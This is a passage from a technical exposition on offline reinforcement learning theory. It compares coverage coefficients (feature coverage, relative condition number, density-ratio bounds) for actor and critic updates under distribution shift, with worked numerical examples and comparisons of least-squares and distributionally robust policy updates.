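
so the transfer is exact. The second moment of the weight is

E_{d^D}[ω²] = μᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹μ = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = C_feat

The bound on the comparator's average residual therefore comes from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to E_{d^D}[ω e], just as the second-moment bound comes from applying it to E_{d^D}[ρ e].

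In the example at θ = 0, ω is 1/2 for action 1 and −1/2 for action 0 in both states. The density ratio in s_1 is 1500 for action 1 and 500 for action 0, and it is zero in s_2. For any residual of the form u(a − 1/2), averaging over the data with either weight gives u/4, which is the residual's average under the comparator.

A density ratio is never negative and averages to one over the data, because it converts one probability distribution into another. The correction weight ω need not have either property. It is linear in the score, which averages to zero under π_k in every state. So if π_k gives every action a positive probability, ω is positive for some actions and negative for others in any state where it is not zero for all actions. The constant function 1 is not linear in the score, because it does not average to zero under π_k. Exact transfer of that function, which would give E_{d^D}[ω]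 = 1, is therefore not guaranteed. In the example, ω averages to zero over the data.

Li and colleagues also give a centred version that does average to one. Let μ_D be the mean score in the data and Σ̄ the covariance matrix of the score there, which they assume is invertible. The centred weight is

ω̄(s, a) = 1 + (μ − μ_D)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (φ_k(s, a) − μ_D)

The second term averages to zero over the data, so E_{d^D}[ω̄] = 1. Multiplying ω̄ by uᵀφ_k and averaging gives uᵀμ_D + (μ − μ_D)ᵀu = uᵀμ, so the transfer is still exact. The centred weight also transfers constants, which makes it suitable for an error that consists of a linear function of the score plus a fixed offset. In return, its second moment is larger:

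E_{d^D}[ω̄²] = 1 + (μ − μ_D)ᵀ Σ̄⁻¹ (μ − μ_D)

In the example, ω̄ is the comparator's probability of each action divided by that action's probability in the data, with no adjustment for how rare the state is. It equals 3/2 for action 1 and 1/2 for action 0, and its second moment is 1.25.

Here the centred weight ω̄ is a valid reweighting of the data, but in general it can be negative. For example, if the scores −1, 0 and 1 are equally common in the data and the comparator's score is always 1, then ω̄ is −0.5, 1 and 2.5 at those three scores.

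### The weight as a projection of the density ratio

Suppose that the density ratio has a finite second moment and someone fits it by least squares as a linear function of the score, using the data distribution. The fitted coefficients are

Σ⁻¹ E_{d^D}[φ_k ρ] = Σ⁻¹μ

because averaging ρφ_k over the data gives the comparator's mean score. The fitted function is therefore ω. In geometric terms, ω is the projection of the density ratio onto the linear functions of the score.

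The remainder ρ − ω averages to zero when multiplied by any linear function of the score, including ω itself. The second moments therefore add up:

E_{d^D}[ρ²] = E_{d^D}[ω²] + E_{d^D}[(ρ − ω)²]

Since E_{d^D}[ω²] = C_feat and the last term cannot be negative,

C_feat ≤ E_{d^D}[ρ²] ≤ C

In the example, the second moment of the density ratio splits into 0.25 for the projection and 1249.75 for the remainder. Nearly all of it comes from how rare s_1 is in the data. The score is the same function of the action in both states, so this rarity does not affect how a linear residual transfers.

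The first inequality is strict if the data contain, in each of their states, every action that π_k might take. Equality would require the density ratio to be linear in the score at all these state-action pairs. The score averages to zero under π_k in each state, so the ratio would too. Because the ratio is never negative, it would then have to be zero for every action π_k might take, which contradicts its average of one over the data.

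The centred weight is the projection of ρ onto the linear functions of the score plus constants. This set is larger than the linear functions alone, so the centred weight's second moment lies between C_feat and E_{d^D}[ρ²]. When the comparator visits state-action pairs that are missing from the data, there is no finite density ratio, but ω still exists if μ lies in the range of Σ.

### Covering the mean or covering every direction

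C_feat bounds the average residual under the comparator, in which positive and negative errors can cancel. Bounding the average squared residual takes a different coefficient. Let Σ_cp = E_{d^π_cp}[φ_k φ_kᵀ] be the comparator's counterpart of Σ. The relative condition number is

κ = max_{u≠0} (uᵀΣ_cp u) / (uᵀΣu)

and it gives E_{d^π_cp}[e²] ≤ κ · E_{d^D}[e²] for every linear residual. The order of the coefficients follows from one chain of inequalities:

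(uᵀμ)² = (E_{d^π_cp}[uᵀφ_k])² ≤ E_{d^π_cp}[(uᵀφ_k)²] ≤ C · E_{d^D}[(uᵀφ_k)²]

These are the same two steps as in the density bound. Dividing by uᵀΣu and maximising over u gives

C_feat ≤ κ ≤ C

The gap between C_feat and κ comes from the variance of the residual under the comparator. In the rare-state example, the score has size 1/2 for both actions, so Σ_cp = Σ = 1/4 and κ = 1. C_feat is smaller because a quarter of the comparator's scores are negative and partly cancel the positive ones.

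The actor's regret contains err_k, which is an average residual, so C_feat is enough to bound it. We need κ to show that the update closely matches the critic at most of the pairs the comparator visits, or to bound the average absolute error, because large errors of opposite sign can average to zero. Jiang and Xie make a similar distinction for value functions. Covering the mean feature is enough to estimate a policy's return, but accurately estimating the value function across a whole distribution of states and actions requires coverage in the squared sense.

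Model-based methods also use κ. *Pessimistic Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Coverage*, by Uehara and Sun, analyses a learner that estimates the transition probabilities. The learner keeps every candidate model whose predictions on the data are close to those of the best-fitting model, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over these models. The paper measures a model's error by the squared distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. This error is never negative, so errors at different state-action pairs cannot cancel.

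Uehara and Sun's coefficient compares the average error under the comparator with the average error on the data, and takes the worst case over the candidate models. It is at most C. For low-rank processes, in which each transition probability is an inner product of a feature vector for (s, a) and another for s′, they refine it to κ for the true features. The learner does not have to know these features if the true model is among the candidates. They trace κ to earlier work on online learning, and note that density ratios can quickly become extremely large when the states are continuous.

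### Two more coefficients for linear features

Some pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of each state-action pair by a penalty that reflects how little data supports it. For linear features φ, Jiang and Xie describe a penalty proportional to √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ / n), where n is the number of samples. The loss relative to the comparator is at most a multiple of the average penalty along the comparator's trajectories. Up to small differences, the coefficient that plays the role of C in this guarantee is

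( E_{d^π_cp}[ √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) ] )²

The square root is the length of φ when Σ⁻¹ defines distance. Let Λ be the sum of φφᵀ over the n samples, which is about nΣ. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction of φ. A penalty of this kind is therefore large where that number is small.

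The squared expected length is at least C_feat, because the length of an average vector cannot exceed the average length, and at most d · κ, where d is the number of features. Ye and colleagues obtain the same factor of d for their own coverage coefficient, which is at most d/c if the data's second-moment matrix is at least c times the comparator's in every direction. That condition corresponds to κ ≤ 1/c.

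Either κ or the squared expected length can be the larger. With a single feature, the squared expected length is at most κ. With d features, if the comparator's distribution is the same as the data distribution and all feature vectors have equal length under Σ⁻¹, then κ = 1 and the squared expected length is d.

The simplest bound uses λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If no feature vector is longer than G, then φᵀΣ⁻¹φ ≤ G²/λ_min at every pair, so G²/λ_min bounds C_feat, κ and the squared expected length from above. This bound holds for every comparator, and the learner can estimate λ_min from the recorded pairs alone. C_feat also requires μ, an average over the comparator's occupancy. That occupancy depends on the unknown transitions, so the learner must account for them to estimate μ, unless it has examples of the comparator's behaviour.

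This bound can be very loose because it ignores the comparator. It is never below d, because λ_min is at most G²/d. With a separate indicator feature for each state-action pair, λ_min is the frequency of the rarest pair. The bound is then at least the number of pairs, as Jiang and Xie point out, even when the data came from the comparator itself and C = 1.

The table gives all four quantities for such indicator features in the two-state process. The data come from the coin flip, and the comparator always takes action 1.

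| Coefficient | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature coverage coefficient | μᵀΣ⁻¹μ | 2.67 |
| Relative condition number | max_u uᵀΣ_cp u / uᵀΣu | 4 |
| Squared expected length | (E_{d^π_cp}[√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)])² | 4.98 |
| Smallest-eigenvalue bound | G²/λ_min | 8 |

### Enlarging the class of errors

The first two values in the table match the second-moment coefficient and C from the original calculation for this process. They must, because every function of state and action is a linear function of the indicators. More generally, adding features can only raise C_feat and κ, since both are maxima over the possible errors. If the class contains all functions, the ratio based on the average error becomes

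max_e (E_{d^π_cp}[e])² / E_{d^D}[e²] = E_{d^D}[ρ²]

with the maximum at e = ρ. The ratio based on the squared error becomes

max_e E_{d^π_cp}[e²] / E_{d^D}[e²] = C

with the maximum at an error that is nonzero only at the pair with the largest density ratio. Jiang and Xie give the second moment as the limit in both cases, but this is correct only for the average error.

The rare-state example shows how much the size of the class matters. At θ = 0, we can compare the policy with a shared parameter to one with a separate parameter for each state. The critic is compatible with both.

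| Possible errors | Ratio for the average error | Ratio for the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the score, one shared parameter | 0.25 | 1 |
| Linear in the score, one parameter per state | 250 | 1,000 |
| Any function of state and action | 1,250 | 1,500 |

With one parameter per state, only the 0.1% of the data from s_1 informs the parameter that matters, and both ratios rise by a factor of 1,000. If s_1 is missing from the data, both ratios become infinite. Linearity therefore makes C_feat small only if the features also connect the comparator's states to states in the data.

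Both κ and the second-moment coefficient lie between C_feat and C, but neither bounds the other. The table shows that with the shared parameter, κ is 1 and the second-moment coefficient is 1,250. With the indicator features in the two-state process, κ is larger, at 4 compared with 2.67.

### How the coefficient changes during training

C compares two fixed distributions and stays the same throughout training. C_feat depends on the score of the current policy and changes with every update. In the rare-state example with the shared parameter, let p = σ(θ) be the policy's probability of taking action 1. Then μ = 3/4 − p and Σ = 1/4 + (p − 1/2)², so

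C_feat = (3/4 − p)² / (1/4 + (p − 1/2)²)

| θ | Probability of action 1 | C_feat | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log 3 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| log 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
| log 9 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

C_feat is at most 9/8 for every θ in this example, so a bound for the whole run can use 9/8 instead of 1,500.

At θ = log 3 the policy equals the comparator, and C_feat is zero. The same is true for any differentiable policy when π_k = π_cp, because a policy's score averages to zero under its own actions in every state. Every linear residual then averages to zero under the comparator, however inaccurate the fit. κ stays positive because the squared residuals do not cancel. The density coefficients cannot fall below 1, so they cannot reflect the cancellation of the unsquared residuals.

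The mean score is also the negative gradient of D_k, the average divergence between the comparator and the current policy. Only the term −log π_θ(a | s) in the divergence depends on θ, and its gradient is the negative score. C_feat is therefore the squared length of the gradient of D_k, measured with Σ⁻¹. If the policy class does not contain the comparator, C_feat is zero at any policy in the class that minimises the divergence, provided the minimum exists.

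By contrast, the second moment of the centred weight ω̄ is always 1.25 in the example, because μ − μ_D and the covariance of the score are both 1/4 for every θ. It does not fall to zero when the policy equals the comparator, because a weight that averages to one has a second moment of at least 1.

### When the coefficient affects the result

With a compatible critic and enough data, exact regression leaves no residual, so the actor's bound needs no coverage coefficient. C_feat matters when some step of the calculation leaves a nonzero linear residual.

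One cause is stopping the numerical solver early, when the average loss on the sample is within ζ of its minimum. The burn-in condition then gives uᵀΣu ≤ 2ζ, so C_feat can replace C in the earlier bound of √(2Cζ):

|err_k| ≤ √(2 C_feat ζ)

In the rare-state example at θ = 0 with ζ = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.007 with C_feat and 0.55 with C.

Regularisation also leaves a residual, even with unlimited data. Suppose that the learner adds a penalty α‖v‖² to the squared loss, for example to stabilise a matrix that is almost singular. The solution shrinks towards zero, and the remaining error is

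u = α(Σ + αI)⁻¹w_k

In a direction where Σ has eigenvalue λ, the mean squared residual on the data is α²λ/(α + λ)² times the squared component of w_k. This factor is largest at λ = α, where it equals α/4. Therefore

|err_k| ≤ (1/2) ‖w_k‖ √(α C_feat)

With α = 0.01, the bound in the example is 0.025 and the actual error is about 0.010. Using C instead would give a bound of 1.9. A norm limit B_L too small to include w_k shrinks the solution in a similar way.

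The third cause is noise in the advantages. The label A_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) − f_k(s, π_k) requires an average over the policy's actions. With few actions the learner can compute this average exactly, but with continuous actions it may have to estimate it from sampled actions. Suppose that this adds independent noise with mean zero and variance τ² to each of the N labels, and that the norm limit does not bind. Given the recorded pairs, the fitted direction is correct on average, and the variance of the comparator's average residual is

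τ² μᵀΣ̂⁻¹μ / N ≤ 2τ² C_feat / N

where Σ̂ is the sample version of Σ and the inequality again uses the burn-in condition. The number of parameters d does not appear. By contrast, the root mean squared residual on the sample is about τ√(d/N), because it includes the noise in every direction. Multiplying that figure by √C_feat would still give a valid bound, but it would be too large by a factor of about √d, since random noise rarely points in the worst direction.

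In the example, estimating f(s, π_k) from a single sampled action adds noise with variance 1/4 at θ = 0. With 10,000 pairs, the comparator's average residual has a standard deviation of about 0.0025. If each state had its own parameter, only the roughly ten pairs from s_1 would determine the update there, and the standard deviation would be about 0.08.

These improvements apply only to the part of the error that is linear in the score. The term √(Cε_CFA) in the regression guarantee comes from the part of the critic's advantage that no linear function of the score can match, and C_feat does not bound that term.

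## When the policy features cannot express the estimated advantage

If the critic uses features that the policy lacks, regressing the estimated advantage on the policy's features can leave an error that is large under the comparator policy's distribution, even when C_feat is small.

### Separating the misfit from the linear error

As before, v_k* is the best fit with unlimited data and v_k is the direction that the learner uses. With φ_k for the score, the misfit is r_k = A_k − v_k*ᵀφ_k, and the error in the regret bound splits into two parts:

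err_k = E_{d^π_cp}[ r_k ] + E_{d^π_cp}[ (v_k* − v_k)ᵀφ_k ]

The second part is linear in the score, so it is at most √C_feat times the square root of the excess loss L_k(v_k) − L_k(v_k*), whether or not the actor and critic are compatible. C_feat can therefore replace C in the estimation term of the least-squares guarantee.

For the first part, Li and colleagues prove the bound √(C ε_CFA), which would hold for any function with the same mean square. But r_k is the residual of a least-squares fit, so it satisfies E_{d^D}[r_k φ_k] = 0. The correction weight ω is linear in the score, which gives E_{d^D}[ω r_k] = 0 as well. Subtracting ω from the density ratio ρ therefore changes nothing:

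E_{d^π_cp}[r_k] = E_{d^D}[ρ r_k] = E_{d^D}[(ρ − ω) r_k]

The second moment of ρ − ω is E_{d^D}[ρ²] − C_feat, because ω is the projection of ρ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a sharper bound, which Li and colleagues do not state:

|E_{d^π_cp}[r_k]| ≤ √( (E_{d^D}[ρ²] − C_feat) · ε_CFA )

Here C_feat is μᵀΣ⁻¹μ in the current round, not its maximum over all rounds. The bound is at most √(C ε_CFA) because E_{d^D}[ρ²] ≤ C. The two sides of the bound are equal when r_k is proportional to ρ − ω, so no smaller factor works for every misfit.

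The second moment of ρ depends only on the comparator and the data, so when C_feat is low, almost all of that second moment multiplies the misfit.

The same identity appears in econometrics. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) studies how much an estimated causal effect changes when a regression omits a relevant variable. It shows that the bias is the average product of two errors, one in the regression function and one in the weight that turns the regression function into the effect. In the policy update, these errors are r_k and ρ − ω. The paper also writes the bias as the product of the two errors' sizes and their correlation. The bound above assumes the worst case, a correlation of 1 or −1.

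### Two failures with the same low coefficient

In the two-instance bandit, the score equals the critic's advantage in s_1 and minus the advantage in s_2. At θ = 0 the advantage is a − 1/2, so the product of advantage and score is 1/4 in s_1 and −1/4 in s_2. The data weight the two states equally, so these products cancel, least squares returns v = 0, and the whole advantage is misfit. In M₊, where every trajectory starts in s_1, the comparator's average misfit is 0.25, which is also the regret at θ = 0, so the update makes no progress.

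The feature coverage coefficient is 0.25, the same as in the compatible version of the problem, where least squares fits perfectly. The coefficient doesn't depend on the critic, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

C_feat cannot replace C in the misfit bound in general, even though √(C_feat ε_CFA) happens to equal the true error in this bandit. The rare-state example with the shared parameter, where every trajectory starts in s_1, gives a counterexample if the reward in s_1 is reversed to 1 − a, the reward in s_2 remains a, and the comparator takes action 1 with probability 1/4. Because 99.9% of the data comes from s_2, least squares returns v = 0.998. This is nearly the opposite of the correct value for s_1, yet the mean squared misfit on the data is only 0.001.

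| Quantity at θ = 0 | Two-instance bandit (M₊) | Rare state with reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| C_feat | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second moment of the density ratio | 2.5 | 1,250 |
| C | 3 | 1,500 |
| ε_CFA | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Average misfit under the comparator | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| √(C_feat ε_CFA), not a valid bound | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| √((E_{d^D}[ρ²] − C_feat) ε_CFA) | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| √(C ε_CFA) | 0.87 | 1.22 |

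In the rare-state problem, the product with C_feat is too small by a factor of about 30. The two valid bounds are of little use because the misfit is at most 1 at every state-action pair. Least squares gives v = 0.998 in every later round too, so θ keeps rising and the return falls towards zero, while the comparator's return is 3/4.

### How least squares amplifies a small misfit

The reversed reward is an extreme case, since no single v works in both states. Least squares can also fail when a good fit exists. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, consider regression in which some candidate function is within ε_∞ of the truth everywhere, so its mean squared error is at most ε_∞² under any distribution. They prove that least squares can still pick a function whose squared error on the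 target distribution is almost C ε_∞², even with infinite data.

For example, let the target distribution be uniform over 1% of the data, so that C = 100. One candidate is wrong by 0.05 everywhere. A second is wrong by slightly less than 0.5 on that 1% and exact elsewhere. The second has a slightly lower mean squared error on the data, so least squares selects it, but its mean squared error on the target is about 100 times that of the first.

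Amortila and colleagues avoid this amplification with disagreement-based regression, which compares two candidates only at the points where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. A candidate's large error in one region then cannot be offset by tiny improvements everywhere else. The remaining squared error is of order ε_∞², with no factor of C. However, they also show that no method that must choose from the given class can avoid the amplification if the only assumption is a small mean squared misfit on the data, which is the kind of misfit ε_CFA measures.

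### The distributionally robust policy update

Li and colleagues' second method replaces the squared loss with weighted averages of the residual. If the learner knew the density ratio ρ, it could look for a v that makes the average of ρ(A_k − vᵀφ_k) over the data zero. Since it does not, the method considers every weight that could be a density ratio with coverage coefficient C,

W = { w : 0 ≤ w(s, a) ≤ C for all (s, a), E_{d^D}[w] = 1 }

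and chooses the v with ‖v‖ ≤ V_max that minimises the worst case:

ℓ_k(v) = max_{w∈W} | E_{d^D}[ w (A_k − vᵀφ_k) ] |

The true density ratio is in W, so err_k ≤ ℓ_k(v_k).

For a given sign of the residual, the worst weight is easy to find. It puts the maximum weight C on the pairs with the largest residuals, until the weights average to one. This uses up a fraction 1/C of the data, so the loss is the average residual over the worst 1/C of the data. In finance, this average is called the conditional value-at-risk. With ten pairs and C = 4, it is the average over the worst two and a half pairs, with the third-largest residual counted at half weight. An equivalent formula, for a residual Z, is

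max_{w∈W} E_{d^D}[wZ] = min_τ { τ + C · E_{d^D}[ max(Z − τ, 0) ] }

where the best τ is the residual at the boundary of the worst 1/C.

This formula turns the update into a convex program. Let e_i(v) be the residual at the i-th of N recorded pairs. The learner minimises z over v, z, two thresholds τ₊ and τ₋, and 2N non-negative variables c₊ᵢ and c₋ᵢ, subject to

z ≥ τ₊ + (C/N) Σ_i c₊ᵢ and c₊ᵢ ≥ e_i(v) − τ₊

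z ≥ τ₋ + (C/N) Σ_i c₋ᵢ and c₋ᵢ ≥ −e_i(v) − τ₋

‖v‖ ≤ V_max

The first line covers positive residuals and the second covers negative ones. If the norm is the largest absolute coordinate or the sum of absolute coordinates, the problem is a linear program. With the Euclidean norm, it is a second-order cone program, which standard solvers can also solve.

Let ε̃_CFA be an upper bound, valid in every round, on the smallest robust loss that any allowed v achieves. With high probability, and up to constants, the regret then satisfies

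Reg_K/K ≲ V_max√(βD_1/K) + ε̃_CFA + V_max(G + 1)√(C Comp_D/N) + terms of order 1/N

where Comp_D is a logarithmic measure of the size of the classes. Unlike the least-squares guarantee, this one does not involve λ_min. However, its sampling term remains even when the actor and critic are compatible. The method itself can still be exact in that case. If C > 1, the robust loss on the sample is zero only when every recorded residual is zero, so the solution is w_k whenever w_k satisfies the norm limit and the recorded scores span the parameter space.

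### Comparing the two biases

Any weight in W has E_{d^D}[w²] ≤ C · E_{d^D}[w] = C. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the least-squares solution v_k* gives

ℓ_k(v_k*) ≤ √C · √(E_{d^D}[r_k²]) ≤ √(C ε_CFA)

The robust solution has the lowest loss, so if v_k* satisfies the norm limit, the solution's bias is also at most √(C ε_CFA), and it can be much smaller. If some allowed v matches the advantage to within ε_∞ everywhere, the robust loss of that v is at most ε_∞, because the weights are non-negative and average to one. The corresponding bound for least squares is √C · ε_∞.

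Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, had compared the same two approaches for critics. When the function class does not contain the optimal value function, their squared-loss method has a bias proportional to the square root of the product of a coverage coefficient and the squared Bellman error. The bias of their method with explicit weights depends only on the worst weighted average of the Bellman error. This average is never larger than the squared-loss bias if the weight class contains exactly the density ratios of the relevant policies. Adding weights that correspond to no real policy can reduce this benefit.

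The class W contains many such weights, and the two-instance bandit shows what they cost. With C = 3, the loss is the average residual over the worst third of the data. The residuals have size (1 − v)/2 in s_1 and (1 + v)/2 in s_2, so for v between −1 and 1

ℓ(v) = 1/2 + |v|/4

The robust update therefore also returns v = 0, with a worst-case loss of 1/2. That loss is closer to the true error of 0.25 than either bound in the table, but the policy still does not improve, because W contains the density ratios for both M₊ and M₋, which require updates in opposite directions.

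In the rare-state problem with the reversed reward, the robust update does better than least squares. With C = 1,500 it again returns v = 0, so the regret stays at 0.25 instead of rising towards 0.75. It does this by giving the largest weight to pairs that make up less than 0.1% of the data. With 10,000 recorded pairs, the worst 1/C of the sample is fewer than seven pairs, which is why C appears in the sampling term.

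The learner also has to supply C, which least squares does not need, and cannot determine its true value from the logs. If C is set too low, the density ratio may lie outside W and the guarantee fails. In the bandit, setting C = 1 leaves only the constant weight 1 in W. The advantage and the score both average to zero over the data, so the loss is zero for every v, although the true error at v = 0 is 0.25. If C is set too high, the update concentrates on a few extreme residuals that may not matter to the comparator.

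### Data from the comparator

If the comparator itself collected the data, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and C = 1. This can happen when experts supply examples of their own behaviour. The only weight in W is then the constant 1, and the robust update reduces to matching two means:

min_v | m_k − vᵀμ_k |, where m_k = E_{d^π_cp}[A_k] and μ_k = E_{d^π_cp}[φ_k]

This is one equation with as many unknowns as the policy has parameters, so an exact solution usually exists even when the advantage is far from linear in the score. With the Euclidean norm, Li and colleagues' solution is

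v_k = m_k μ_k / ‖μ_k‖²

unless this exceeds the norm limit, in which case they shorten it to length V_max.

The direction μ_k is the negative gradient of the divergence D_k. Behaviour cloning minimises the same divergence by training a policy to make the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible. When m_k is positive, the robust update is therefore a behaviour cloning step, and the critic affects only its length. To first order, the step lowers D_k by ηm_k.

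When m_k is negative, the step moves the policy away from the comparator. With an exact critic, this happens only when the current policy is better than the comparator. Li and colleagues point out that such rounds do not harm the guarantee, because m_k is also the round's regret and a negative value lowers the average regret.

The exact match fails if μ_k is zero but m_k is nonzero. This can happen when the policy class does not contain the comparator, because the current policy may already be as close to the comparator as the class allows and still have a lower return.

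### A three-state experiment

Li and colleagues compare the two updates on a small problem with data from the comparator. It has three states, and each trajectory starts in one of them with equal probability and stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.9. Action a_1 gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 4 in states 2 and 3, while action a_2 always gives 2. The policy has one parameter and chooses a_1 with probability

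π_θ(a_1 | s) = exp(θc_s) / (exp(θc_s) + exp(−θc_s)), with c = (1, 2, 3)

In the experiment, the comparator always takes a_1, which is the wrong choice in state 1. The mean-matching and least-squares updates both start at θ = 0. The return of mean matching approaches the comparator's, while least squares levels off at a lower return. After 80 rounds, err_k is close to zero for mean matching and clearly larger for least squares.

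With an exact critic, the problem can be checked by hand. The initial policy has a return of 25, and the comparator has a return of 30. Least squares stops at θ ≈ 0.49, where the return is about 29.77. Least squares weights each state by its squared score, and as θ rises, the score shrinks fastest in states 2 and 3. The relative weight of state 1, where a_1 is the worse action, therefore grows until its contribution cancels those of the other two states.

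With no distribution shift, C and the second moment of the density ratio both equal 1. In the table, ε_CFA is the mean squared misfit for the given round.

| Quantity for least squares | θ = 0 | θ ≈ 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Update direction v | 0.32 | 0 |
| Mean squared misfit | 0.268 | 0.047 |
| C_feat | 0.857 | 0.945 |
| Size of the average misfit | 0.143 | 0.023 |
| √((1 − C_feat) ε_CFA) | 0.196 | 0.051 |
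| √(C ε_CFA) | 0.518 | 0.218 |

Subtracting C_feat lowers the bound at the stopping point from 0.218 to 0.051. The reduction is large because a linear function of the score comes close to the constant density ratio.

Mean matching stops at θ ≈ 0.58, where the average advantage is zero and the return is exactly 30. This is not the best policy in the class, since the return is about 30.27 at θ ≈ 0.94. If the update starts there, m_k is negative and θ falls until the return is 30 again. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only that the policy matches the comparator. Pure behaviour cloning would keep raising θ, pass through the best policy and approach a return of 30 from above.

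The experiment shows that matching means can remove a bias that least squares leaves, but the final returns differ by less than 1%. The robust update is meant to help when the density ratio is unknown and the class of weights is large. The experiment does not test that case, because it has only one parameter and no distribution shift, and the mean-matching update had the correct weight from the start.

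### Assumptions about the policy class instead

Online methods can do without compatibility if the policy class has a suitable shape. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, assume variational gradient dominance. Written for returns, with J* as the best return in the class Π, it requires

J* − J(π) ≤ C_⋆ max_{π′∈Π} ⟨∇J(π), π′ − π⟩ + ε_vgd

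for every π in Π, where the gradient is with respect to the action probabilities. A policy far below the best in the class must therefore have an improving direction that points towards another member of the class. If the class is also convex and the fits are accurate, mirror descent with a Euclidean penalty comes within ε_vgd of the best return in the class, at a rate of K^(−2/3).

In their log-linear example, mirror descent converges to the best policy in the class, but an earlier bound based on compatibility allows a final error at least ten times the largest possible return. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), bounds the number of samples that this method and two others need, and measures how well the condition holds in several standard environments.

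These methods collect new data from the current policy in every round, which matters in the two-instance bandit. The bandit's policy class is convex and the return in M₊ is linear in the action probabilities, so the condition holds with C_⋆ = 1 and ε_vgd = 0. An online learner therefore finds the right direction, whereas a local update on the fixed data still fails in M₊ or M₋.

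## Feature coverage in linear value estimation

The actor's regression takes the critic's values as given, but the critic has to learn them from recorded rewards and transitions. If the critic is linear in known features, a coefficient with the same form as C_feat can replace C in its error bound. This requires an assumption about how the features change from one step of a trajectory to the next, which was not needed for the actor.

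### The Bellman error of a linear critic

Let the critic be f(s, a) = wᵀφ(s, a). If the class of linear functions is Bellman-complete, T^π f is also linear in φ, say w′ᵀφ(s, a), so the Bellman error is (w − w′)ᵀφ(s, a). Define the mean feature of π and the second-moment matrix of the features in the data:

φ̄_π = E_{d^π}[φ] and Σ_D = E_{d^D}[φφᵀ]

The critic's error in the return is its average Bellman error under π, divided by 1 − γ. Here that average is (w − w′)ᵀφ̄_π, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

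|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · √C_lin(π) · √(E_{d^D}[(f − T^π f)²]), where C_lin(π) = φ̄_πᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ̄_π

In an actor-critic method, the same step bounds the Bellman error of f_k under the comparator, with √C_lin(π_cp) in place of √C. The class must be complete for every policy π_k that the actor produces, but the data need to cover only the comparator.

Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, showed that C_lin also determines how accurately any method can evaluate a policy in this setting. They analyse fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy, which repeatedly regresses r + γf(s′, π) on the features. With N recorded transitions and rewards between 0 and 1, its error is of order

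(1/(1 − γ)²) · √(C_lin(π)/N)

plus terms that shrink as 1/N. Their lower bound for all estimators nearly matches this. The number of features d appears only in the smaller terms.

One of their examples has a good state and a bad state, and the target policy never leaves the state it is in. It starts in the good state, where its action has features (1, 0). In the bad state its action has features (0, 1). The data contain both states equally often, but with a different action, whose features are (z, 1 − z) in the good state and (1 − z, z) in the bad one. The data contain none of the target's state-action pairs, so C is infinite, yet

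C_lin = 1 + 1/(2z − 1)²

C_lin is 5 at z = 3/4 and 101 at z = 0.55. At z = 1/2 both states have the same recorded features, so they are indistinguishable in the data and C_lin is infinite.

The learner can also estimate C_lin from the logs. Completeness implies that the expected next feature is a linear function of the current one:

E[φ(s′, π) | s, a] = Bφ(s, a)

for some d × d matrix B, where φ(s′, π) is the average feature over the actions of π. If φ_0 is the mean feature at the start of a trajectory, the mean feature after t steps is B^tφ_0. Regressing next features on current ones gives an estimate of B, and therefore of φ̄_π. Duan and Wang use this to derive a confidence bound that depends only on known quantities. No comparable shortcut exists for C, which requires the occupancy of every state-action pair.

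### Why the critic needs more than the actor

C_lin uses the raw features φ, while C_feat uses the score, which is the centred version of φ. Centring removes information that depends only on the state. The actor doesn't need this information, but the critic does because the value of an action depends on which state comes next.

In the two-state process with a shared policy parameter, the score is a − p, where p is the probability of action 1. A complete critic class needs a constant, the action, and an indicator for s_2 as features. The example uses the coin-flip data and a comparator that always takes action 1.

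| Policy's probability of action 1 | C_feat for the actor | C_lin for the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.33 |

C_feat falls to zero as the policy approaches the comparator, but C_lin does not change, because neither the raw features nor the comparator depends on the current policy. Like the second moment of the centred weight, C_lin cannot fall below 1 if the features include a constant.

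The difference is much larger in the rare-state example, where every trajectory starts in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data. C_feat is 0.25 there, but C_lin is 1,000.25 if the critic has a feature for the action and a separate offset for each state. Almost all of C_lin comes from the rare state's offset, which the actor never uses but a critic needs if it has to estimate the return.

### Three algorithms for linear critics

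The main algorithms differ in their assumptions about the process and their measures of coverage. In the table, n is the number of samples, and the coverage quantities for the first two algorithms apply at each time step.

| Method | Assumption | Coverage quantity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value iteration | Transitions and rewards linear in φ | (E_{d^π_cp}[√(φᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ)])² | n^(−1/2) |
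| Linear actor-critic | Class nearly complete for log-linear policies | φ̄ᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ̄ | n^(−1/2), plus a misfit term |
| Primal-dual method | Transitions and rewards linear in φ | φ̄ᵀΣ_D⁻²φ̄, or φ̄ᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ̄ if Σ_D is known | n^(−1/4) |

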